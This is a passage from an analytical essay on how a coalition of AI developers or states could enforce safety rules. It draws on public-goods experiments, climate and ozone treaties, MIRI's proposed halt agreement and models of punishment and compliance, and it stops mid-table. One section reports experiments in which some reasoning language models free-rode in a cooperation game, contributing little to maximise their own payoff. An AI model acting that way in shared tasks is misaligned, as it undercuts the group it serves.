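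The experiment does not settle why. People may feel more obliged to follow a rule their group has chosen. A successful vote also shows them that most of the others wanted the penalty, which is a good reason to expect those others to cooperate. The second explanation would be more useful for developers because it doesn't require a company to feel obliged. Rivals could learn something about a company's intentions from its public vote for strict inspections, provided that the vote could leave the company worse off. If companies expect the proposal to fail, they can vote for it with little risk, so their votes reveal little about their intentions.

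### What recurs across the experiments

In *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier (2020) reviewed two decades of experiments in which people could change the rules before playing. They found that nearly all the available institutions improved cooperation once in place, but that people did not always adopt them. Those who voted in favour were often cooperative themselves or expected others to be.

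The review identifies three main obstacles: the cost of the institution, incentives to free ride that remain after it exists, and too few opportunities to learn. The experiments already described illustrate all three. Markussen and colleagues' players avoided formal sanctions when these were expensive. Kosfeld and colleagues' players turned down organisations that left an outsider free to exploit them. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment and its replications, sanctions lost money in the first round, so anyone judging by that round would have rejected them.

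Detemple and Kosfeld's group-size effect is newer than the review and rests on a single experiment with 40 groups, 11 of which had 12 members. They ran it online during the pandemic with students from one German university. The pattern is plausible, because a veto becomes more likely in any group as more members can cast one, but the failure rates could easily differ elsewhere.

The preference for punishment over no punishment is also less universal than the original study suggested. Gürerk and colleagues called sanctions the "undisputed winner", which describes the results from Zurich much better than those from Oxford. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against applying their results to places with different cultural traditions. They had planned to include New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic prevented it. They also kept the price of punishment fixed, so they could not test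 how expensive it could become before people abandoned it.

### Language models choose rewards

AI systems play these games differently from people. For *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Gürerk and colleagues' game in early 2025. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with the same multiplier and the same prices for rewards and punishments as the original. The instructions gave the models the rules and the history of play but no goal.

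Some of the models were reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini could do this at three levels of effort.

| | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 93% (last round) | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
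| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

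The people used punishment more than rewards, while every model did the opposite. In this game a reward only moves a token from one player to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If nobody punishes, average earnings are 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. This formula predicts 48.2 tokens for GPT-4o's copies, which earned 48.1. Llama's copies contributed 5 tokens more, so the formula predicts about 51, but they earned 46.8. Punishment presumably destroyed the difference, which more than cancelled the benefit of their higher contributions even though they gave many rewards for every punishment.

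The reasoning models contributed less than the others. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. One of its explanations was that the community it had chosen had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is the textbook analysis of the game, but by following it, o1-mini's copies earned less than they would have if everyone had contributed even a little and nobody had punished.

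The paper's subtitle overstates the results by saying that reasoning models "become free-riders". At medium effort, every copy of o3-mini chose the community with sanctions in every round, and none gave 5 tokens or fewer. They stuck to contributing about half their tokens. Two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, played only one game each because of the expense, so their averages could easily be due to chance. Human players also had 30 rounds to learn, while the models had 15. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may behave quite differently.

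In a more recent working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested another family of models, Qwen 2.5, at sizes from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The models played the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. When people cannot punish, they usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

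The Qwen models contributed more when the instructions described a game with no fixed end than when they specified the number of rounds. Yet the models did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the instructions said which round that was. Teo interprets this as the models recognising the type of game without reasoning through the specific one they were playing. Other models' cooperation did collapse in the final round of games with a known end, according to a benchmark of 25 models across 38 games that Teo cites.

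If a coalition simulated its members with GPT-4o, the results would suggest that it can do without penalties, while results from o1-mini would suggest that most members prefer a coalition without enforcement and then cheat. Neither model behaves much like the people in the original experiment, who joined the community with sanctions, used them, and then needed them less.

### From students to developers and states

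Student volunteers earned an average of about €12 in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment and €24 in the one by Kosfeld and colleagues. They had equal resources, knew exactly what everyone had contributed, and did not have to answer to shareholders or voters. Frontier developers differ on all these points, though not every difference makes cooperation harder.

The number of rounds matters most. Many of the encouraging results come from people who tried sanctions, lost money at first and then saw contributions rise. An AI coalition may choose its enforcement rule once and keep it for years, so its members will be more like players in an early round than in round 30. Companies can learn from other people's experience, but they will still bear the early costs, and a developer whose investors expect results this year may not wait for the benefits. A trial period with small penalties would give members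 some of the experience the students got from playing.

The results on what groups vote for apply less well when members can hide what they do. Players in Ertan and colleagues' experiment could safely restrict punishment to low contributors because the computer identified them without error. If developers can hide how much testing they do, the same rule would punish those that honestly report little testing and miss those that lie. Members that foresee this may vote against any punishment until there are inspectors they trust. Companies also have lawyers who can dispute what counts as a contribution, which the students in the experiment could not do.

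The benefit of having voted probably transfers poorly to companies and states. The students who voted also decided how much to contribute. In a company, the chief executive might vote for a rule that an engineering team then has to follow without having had a say. A president who takes office in January 2029 will not have voted for anything the current administration accepts. States do ratify treaties partly to bind their successors, but they rely on law and reputation more than on the successor's sense of having chosen the rule.

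Large stakes could weaken or strengthen the reluctance to accept enforcement that leaves a serious rival outside. Someone who rejects an unequal deal to make a point may be less willing to do so when it costs billions. But the students who refused to go ahead without the last member were objecting only to an outsider earning more, whereas a developer or state that accepts limits while a close rival stays free could also lose the race. Even a member with no interest in fairness would then have a reason to refuse. This reluctance is therefore the laboratory result most likely to hold among developers and states, and it may well be stronger there.

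## Would enough developers and states join?

The students in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment often rejected an organisation of three when the fourth player could profit from staying out. Governments face a similar choice when they negotiate treaties, and no higher authority can make them join. Economists who study environmental treaties therefore look for a stable coalition, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Their results are mostly discouraging. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled agreements without an outside enforcer in two ways and concluded both times that they often achieve little.

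### Three careful parties out of ten

In a simple model, ten identical parties, which could be developers or states, each decide whether to take a precaution. Taking it lowers a party's own payoff by 2.5 but raises every party's payoff by 1, including its own. If all ten take it, each gains 7.5. A party that takes it alone loses 1.5, so without an agreement nobody does. Some of the parties can form a coalition that requires its members to take the precaution whenever they gain from it as a group. Parties outside the coalition don't take it.

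| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 0.5 | 3 |
| Four | 1.5 | 4 |
| Nine | 6.5 | 9 |
| Ten | 7.5 | – |

Two members would lose 0.5 each by taking the precaution, so they don't take it. Three members would gain 0.5 each, and their coalition is stable. If one leaves, the other two stop taking the precaution and the one that left earns nothing. A fourth party earns 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.

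Three careful parties produce only 30 per cent of the gain that ten would. All ten would also rather stay outside the coalition than be members, so each may wait for three others to join first.

The size of a stable coalition depends on the cost of the precaution. If the cost is 8.5 instead of 2.5, a coalition needs nine members before it is worth having, and nine is stable. But full cooperation then earns the ten parties only 15 in total, instead of 75. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, finds more generally that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the most benefit. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that at most three countries join a climate treaty under one common set of assumptions about costs and benefits.

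These results assume that a party thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, give parties more foresight and find that efficient coalitions can then hold together without outside enforcement. Foresight would help in the ten-party example too. A member of a coalition of nine earns 6.5. If it left, two more would follow, leaving a stable coalition of six, and the first to leave would earn 6. That coalition is stable because another departure would set off more until only three members remained, and the party that started it would earn 3 instead of 3.5. But this works only if a party cares about what happens after it leaves.

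Some AI risks also don't add up in the way the example assumes. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, three careful parties out of ten might protect nobody. Suppose the precaution is worth 10 to each party if all ten take it and nothing otherwise. A party that expects the other nine to be careful gains a net 7.5 by joining them and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to free ride. However, one party that doubts the danger or the other parties can ruin the agreement for everyone. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". Frontier AI probably has both problems to some degree, since one developer's precautions reduce the risk somewhat but can't prevent a disaster elsewhere.

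### How to bring in a fourth party

A penalty of 1.5 on outsiders would cut the fourth party's earnings outside from 3 to 1.5, which is what it earns by joining. With any larger penalty, it does better inside. The same is true of each party after it, so if they believe the threat, all ten join and nobody has to carry it out. If staying out also gave a party a lead over its rivals worth 2, the penalty would have to exceed 3.5.

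The coalition must also be able to afford the penalties it threatens. In many of the experiments, one unit of spending removes three from the target, so each penalty of 1.5 costs the coalition 0.5. Three members facing seven outsiders would have to spend 3.5 in total, more than twice what their coalition earns them. Four members could afford it, since penalising six outsiders costs 3 and they earn 6. But a fifth member would also have to pay its share of the cost of penalising the rest. It would earn 2 inside and 2.5 outside, so the penalty would have to rise above 2.25 to bring it in.

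A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds no one until enough parties have joined, avoids the expense. If the threshold is ten, any party that refuses gives up 7.5. But if the tenth party refuses anyway, the other nine would earn 6.5 each by going ahead without it, so they have a reason to drop the clause, and the tenth then earns 9. The clause is believable only if the others would prefer no agreement to one without the missing party.

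The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a clause of this kind, which let it take effect only after countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. When the United States refused to ratify, the treaty needed most of the other large emitters, which put them in a strong bargaining position. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their land and forests absorb, as Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. They then ratified a treaty that did less for the climate. Barrett thinks the clause did little to change anyone's behaviour.

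Promises to do more if others do more also have a poor record. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on the condition that other rich countries adopt it too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did the same, but ended up with a target of 8 per cent. The ten-party example suggests why such offers fail. If one party promises to be careful in return for another's caution, the other party would gain 1 from the promise but lose 1.5 by being careful. If two parties make the promise jointly, it would gain 2, which is enough. Anthropic's promises to delay if its rivals meet certain conditions have a similar weakness, because no single rival can be sure that its own caution will cause a delay.

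The members could also pay the fourth party to join. Each of the three gains 1 from the fourth party's caution, so each can contribute 0.5 towards the 1.5 that party needs and still earn 1 instead of 0.5. But one of the three could then leave, stop paying and earn 3 if the others remain careful. Barrett similarly concludes that when real treaties use payments, the problem mostly shifts from making countries comply to making rich countries pay.

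Benefits reserved for members work like a penalty on outsiders, but without hurting anyone. A benefit worth a little more than 1.5 would bring in the fourth party. If the members had to provide it themselves for all ten of them, it would use up a fifth of their gains, so a coalition should look for benefits that are valuable but take few resources to share.

A private coalition of developers would find most of this harder than a coalition of states would. Its members can't impose tariffs or border controls, and they could face an antitrust suit if they agreed to boycott outsiders. Their governments can put pressure on outsiders instead, either by requiring every frontier developer to join or by reserving public contracts for those that do, but developers abroad would still be hard to bring in.

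### Trade bans and climate clubs

The most successful penalty on outsiders is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in those chemicals and in products that contain them. According to Barrett's 2008 article, the parties never had to impose the ban. The threat was enough because it was believable, and it was believable because carrying it out would have helped the parties. When some countries stop making a harmful product, production tends to move to countries that have not. A trade ban prevents customers in member countries from buying the goods made there.

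The threat helped with compliance too. When Russia seemed likely to miss its obligations, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and this worked.

The treaty also has a fund that covers poorer countries' costs, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The threat of a trade ban gave countries a reason to join, and Barrett argues that the fund made this threat fairer, because some countries that damage the ozone layer have little interest in protecting it.

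A trade ban makes joining more attractive as membership grows, because a ban by a hundred countries closes more markets than a ban by ten. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, has a trade measure that applies only after enough countries have joined. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a column that Barrett co-wrote, says this design made ratification in every country's interest. The amendment won strong support from both parties in the US Senate.

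The economist William Nordhaus studied a blunter penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In his simulations of 15 regions, the only stable coalitions without tariffs did almost nothing about emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in nearly everyone. A more demanding club needed a heavier penalty, and at $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff could not secure full participation.

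Unlike most punishments, a small tariff can benefit a large importer that imposes it, because foreign suppliers lower their prices to keep its business. This partly answers the question of who pays for enforcement. The gain disappears if the outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs, and Barrett warns that they might, especially if they consider the agreement unfair. He also thinks threats of severe trade restrictions are less believable than threats of mild ones.

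Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. Every country suffered from the damage, substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to sell the new ones. A developer that stops training more capable models has no replacement to sell, although it can keep selling its existing models.

### A coalition that controls the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has designed an agreement that relies heavily on penalties for outsiders. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, led by a council whose first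 members would be the United States and China.

Under the agreement, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

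The agreement would also ban some research. Each year, developers currently need only about a third as many operations as the year before to train a model of a given ability. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one trained today at the upper limit.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries, while MIRI argues in a later post that the agreement can work without every country joining. The two claims are compatible because the coalition would impose the halt on states that had not accepted it. According to MIRI, a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can deter, detect and, if necessary, disrupt a project anywhere.

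This claim rests on how few companies make the necessary equipment. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. An outsider could not easily replace any of these suppliers, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. A shortage of chips would limit what an outsider could build as well as penalize it, whereas a tariff leaves an outsider just as free to pollute.

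MIRI would add import bans on AI services from outside the coalition. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, members would gain from enforcing these bans, because less careful foreign companies could otherwise undercut their own companies. Member states would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would receive technical help.

If a state raced for superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose economic sanctions, then launch cyberattacks on the project, and then seize or disable its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. If it then started to race, it would face the same measures as any other outsider.

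MIRI acknowledges that the coalition would have to pay to monitor every non-member, and that this would discourage states from joining early, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost. It proposes that large economies, including the United States and China, do most of the monitoring at first. This makes joining cheaper for small states, but the agreement then depends even more on the two governments that its supporters most need to persuade.

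### Why states might refuse

Neither the United States nor China was ready for an enforceable agreement in March 2026, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The United States has little reason to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate the industry itself. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which involves inspections or limits. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and working up to a halt, as governments have done in arms control.

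MIRI's exit terms could also discourage states from joining. They make leaving less tempting, but a superpower would have to accept in advance that it could not leave with its computing power intact, and it would have to trust the other members, possibly for decades. Any state would also have to consider the risk of being falsely accused, which under this agreement could lead to an attack on its data centres.

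Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might change governments' minds. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks. They recommend drafting treaties now so that governments can adopt them quickly after an AI disaster. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, waiting for a disaster is dangerous because the first one could cause human extinction. A smaller accident might persuade governments in time.

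Excluded states may also find substitutes for what the coalition withholds. China is already trying to reproduce each part of the chip supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips an outsider needs, and the coalition's ban on research doesn't bind states that never joined. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to catch up this way.

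MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue a forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that failure for two decades, but MIRI argues that it would not survive a similar failure with superintelligence. Sanctions would therefore have to work much better than they did on North Korea, or the coalition would have to use force.

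### Democracies first, or China from the start?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access to them. The supply chain makes this more practical because the companies that MIRI lists are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so a coalition of democracies would start with most of the leverage. Its members are also more likely to let one another's inspectors in.

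*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) objects that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may not be in countries whose governments trust each other. Ryan also thinks a closed club would lack legitimacy. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so an AI-assisted attack could hit them especially hard, but Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification and the most exposed states to help set the standards. He points out that governments built the nuclear inspection system for rivals as well as friends.

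Legitimacy has practical value because a coalition needs customs officers and cloud companies in many countries to help enforce its restrictions. MIRI's plan is also weak on legitimacy, since two powerful states would at first decide for everyone. However, a body with nearly 200 member states would be slower, and few of them could detect a secret training run. It might be best to give the wider membership a say over standards and leave inspections to states with the expertise.

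For limits on training, China's participation matters more than the number of members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates suggest that a pause by democracies alone would gain little time.

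Chip restrictions could help bring China in, but only if they ended when it joined. In the ten-party example, a penalty of 2 for staying out leaves the fourth party with a payoff of 1 outside and 1.5 inside, so it joins. If the penalty applied either way, its payoff inside would be –0.5 and it would stay out. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban applied only to non-parties, whereas Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions even while negotiating with China.

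A coalition could resolve part of the dispute by setting different starting conditions for different rules. Democracies can begin with shared tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators, which would reduce their lead only slightly. Limits on training could take effect only after both the United States and China had accepted them. This minimum participation clause would be more believable than most, because the other members would gain little by going ahead without China. Harstad's work may also be a reason to make the first agreement short. In his model, a coalition with few members may prefer a short agreement in the hope that more countries will join the next one. Staying out becomes less attractive because short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, which makes everyone worse off.

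Rival coalitions would be worse for AI than for the climate. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that if talks among the twenty or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall. Cuts in emissions add up whoever makes them, but two AI coalitions that each feared the other would win might both speed up development.

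### A pause only when tests show danger

Some proposals would require less of their members than a halt would. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could continue to train powerful models, but once a model passed a threshold of computing power, public AI safety institutes would test it periodically during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that work on the model paused. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used.

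The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it needs both the United States and China to be effective. They would let the safety institutes set the compute threshold. Thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

A conditional pause could make membership much more attractive. Suppose only one model in three is dangerous and tests identify the dangerous ones perfectly. In the ten-party example, a careful party would then lose 2.5 only a third of the time, or about 0.83 on average, and would still produce the full benefit of 1 for everyone. It would be better off being careful even if nobody else was, so the coalition would need no penalty to attract members.

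Real tests are nowhere near that good. The UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues agree that the science is immature. A coalition that relies on such tests will miss some dangerous models and pause some harmless ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop sooner because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. MIRI's agreement therefore depends less on tests but requires states to give up far more. Harstad's survey describes the same trade-off in climate treaties, where shallow agreements can attract more members than deep ones.

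Scholefield and colleagues favour trade and a share of AI's benefits over joint research as incentives to join. They discuss an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so every new member would make it more expensive to stay out, as under the Montreal Protocol.

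The treaty's weak point is that each government would be responsible for pausing its own developers. A safety institute might be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if companies in its own country had built it, so other states would have to accept its results. China has no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together do similar work. A government that feared losing the race could pressure its institute to pass a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each developer's own government would still have to order the pause.

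## Would the chosen enforcement survive a breach?

Suppose a coalition member breaks a safety rule after the members have agreed on penalties. The others now have to impose penalties they hoped never to use. Punishing the offender hurts them immediately, while the benefit comes later, if at all. They have to weigh the present against the future, much as the offender did when it decided to cheat.

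### What future losses can deter

In the four-player game, each member earns 32 per round if everyone contributes, a lone cheat earns 44, and everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes. Suppose the game repeats, there are no fines, and members respond to the first breach by never contributing again. Cheating then gains a member 12 once and costs it 12 in every later round. With δ again as the weight that a member gives to the next round, cooperation pays at least as well as cheating if

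32 / (1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of cooperating forever, and the right side is the value of cheating once and then living with the collapse. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5

If the payoff from cheating rises from 44 to 92, the gain from cheating becomes 60, five times what the cheat loses per round from the collapse. The threshold then rises to 60 / 72, or about 0.83.

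A decisive lead in AI would have this effect because it brings customers or military advantage. The lead also protects the cheat afterwards, because the cheat then needs the others' cooperation less.

| Situation | Smallest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| Cheating earns 44 once, then 20 per round | 0.50 |
| The same, but the others take three rounds to notice | 0.79 |
| Cheating earns 92 once, then 20 per round | 0.83 |
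| Cheating earns 44 once, then 30 per round | 0.86 |
| Cheating earns 44 once, then 32 or more per round | None is high enough |

A short race lowers δ. Suppose a round lasts six months and a member values money 5 per cent less for each round it has to wait. Cheating then becomes worthwhile when the chance that the race will be over by the next round reaches about one in eight if the threshold is 0.83, or nearly one in two if it is 0.5.

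If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation is even more fragile. Selfish members cheat in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since they all expect this, they have none to lose in the round before either, and so on back to the first. People don't reason this strictly, and in the fifty-round experiment by Gächter and his colleagues, punishment kept contributions high until close to the end. But a race might last only four or five rounds, so even its first round would be close to the end.

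### Why punishers might forgive

Giving up on cooperation forever is harsher than necessary. With a δ of 0.95, suspending it for two rounds deters a breach that earns 44, and suspending it for six rounds deters one that earns 92. If a round lasts six months, these suspensions last one year and three years.

Even a short suspension hurts the members that impose it, since they too earn 20 instead of 32. After a breach, the offender can propose a fresh start, and all four members gain by accepting. Economists call this the renegotiation problem. A member that expects to be forgiven can earn 44 by cheating and then go straight back to earning 32, so the threat of suspension does not deter it.

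The suspension would be worse in AI than in the game. If members responded to one developer's skipped test by skipping their own, they would increase the risk of a disaster that could hurt them all.

A penalty survives renegotiation only if the punishers do at least as well by imposing it as by forgiving. Suppose the offender has to keep contributing and also pay each of the other three members 4 units per round. The other three then earn 36 each instead of 32, so they have a reason to insist on the penalty. The offender earns 20, the same as it would during a suspension. It has a reason to accept the penalty, because refusing would earn it no more and would delay its return to 32. The drawback, as with any fine shared among members, is that members gain from accusing each other falsely.

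### Who goes first?

Members also have to decide which of them will punish a breach. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. It is a form of second-order free riding, in which each state would rather leave the punishing to others. Thompson adds a political burden to the usual material one, because other states may see the punishment as aggression and oppose it.

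His game has three players: a potential violator, a powerful state that could punish it, and a third state that represents everyone else. Suppose the powerful state loses 10 if it ignores a breach and 6 if it imposes sanctions. If the third state opposes the sanctions, the powerful state loses another 7. It therefore imposes sanctions if it expects support, losing 6 instead of 10, and ignores the breach if it expects opposition, because sanctions would then mean losing 13.

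The third state also weighs two possible losses. Opposing the sanctions would damage its relations with the powerful state, a loss of 3. Supporting them could hurt it politically if they look unjustified. When the breach is obvious, that political loss might be only 1, so the third state supports the sanctions. When the evidence is ambiguous, the loss might be 5, so it opposes them and the breach goes unpunished. The powerful state could still gain its support by offering a concession worth slightly more than 2, since the powerful state's total loss from the sanctions would then be about 8.

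Thompson argues that international institutions help mainly by reducing this ambiguity. They can clarify what a rule means and establish what happened. They also reveal something about the punisher's motives, because a state that only wanted an excuse to hurt a rival would be less willing to go through a slow public procedure. In the case of AI, the United States already restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, so other governments would struggle to tell a penalty for unsafe development from ordinary rivalry. A finding by a neutral inspectorate would make it easier for them to support the penalty.

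Thompson is fairly optimistic about enforcement between states. A powerful state may lose so much from a breach that it is willing to punish alone, and doing so can give it a reputation for upholding the law and for toughness. He also notes that the most effective threats never have to be carried out, so the sanctions people observe come disproportionately from the hardest cases. But he assumes in his model that opposition doesn't make sanctions less painful for the violator. Chip restrictions need cooperation from suppliers in several countries, so opposition there could make the penalty weaker as well as harder to impose.

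### Punishing bad luck

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that someone is secretly overproducing, or only that demand has fallen. Cheating would be safe if the members never responded to low prices, so they agree to compete for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a certain level, and then cooperate again. Nobody cheats in the model, but falls in demand still set off occasional price wars, even though every member knows that demand was the cause.

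An AI coalition with unreliable evidence could face the same problem. Suppose the repeated four-player game has a δ of 0.95, and a breach always sets off an alarm, but so does one in ten rounds in which everyone complies. After each alarm, the members suspend cooperation for just long enough to deter cheating.

| | Suspension needed, accurate alarms | Average earnings | Suspension needed, false alarms | Average earnings |
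|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating earns 44 | 2 rounds | 32 | 2 rounds | 30 |
| Cheating earns 92 | 6 rounds | 32 | 21 rounds | 24 |

False alarms are a nuisance when the temptation to cheat is small, but when it is large, the coalition spends about two thirds of its time punishing breaches that nobody committed. False alarms also make cooperation less valuable, so members have less to lose by cheating and the suspension has to be much longer to deter them. Penalizing only the accused member would waste less.

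The opposite mistake is to ignore suspicious evidence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, allowed certain large radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably too far, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that some observers thought the earlier US silence had contributed to the decision to build there.

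The United States also relied on evidence that its rival could not check. In the 1980s its Defense Department used classified rules to review each test of space-based missile defences. A device often passed because its design had limits that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same argument from Moscow. A developer might similarly insist that an internal model is too limited to fall under a safety rule, for reasons its rivals cannot verify.

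### Do agreements need enforcement at all?

Chayes and Chayes, two American legal scholars, think deterrence gets too much attention. They assume that states generally want to keep their agreements. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, their officials follow rules by habit, and reweighing the pros and cons of every commitment would take a lot of work. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, and their effect is doubtful, so states seldom use them.

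In their view, few breaches are deliberate. They offer three other explanations:

- The treaty is ambiguous, so governments can reasonably disagree about what it requires.
- A government lacks the money, expertise or administrative capacity to comply. This is common when it has to regulate private companies.
- The social and economic changes that the treaty demands take time.

The remedies are clearer rules, technical help and patience. Chayes and Chayes assume that states usually comply, and they defend this as a useful starting point rather than a proven fact. They say nobody could measure the general level of compliance.

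Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra, which can rehearse less and still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. Its few mistakes wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states that don't want to enforce anything can sign treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of that change the depth of cooperation.

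They illustrate the argument with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Deeper cuts benefit both countries more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. With a δ of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment to deter cheating, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The same would apply to AI developers if each further month of delay gave a cheat a larger lead.

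One of their examples is oil pollution from tankers. For more than two decades, limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. After 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. Both sides can use this case. An inspector can spot a missing tank much more easily than an illegal discharge, which supports the emphasis on clear and observable rules. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

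The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to an AI race. The major naval powers agreed to limit their warships, but some knowingly built ships over the limit. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but Downs and colleagues argue that vagueness can't explain the oversized ships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

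Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than either enforcement or dispute resolution. If safe AI became cheaper to build than unsafe AI, a coalition would have much less to enforce. But they argue that governments know how to increase penalties and inspections and know little about producing such changes on purpose.

For AI, the two explanations of breaches lead to different predictions:

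| | If breaches come from ambiguity and incapacity | If breaches come from calculation |
|---|---|---|
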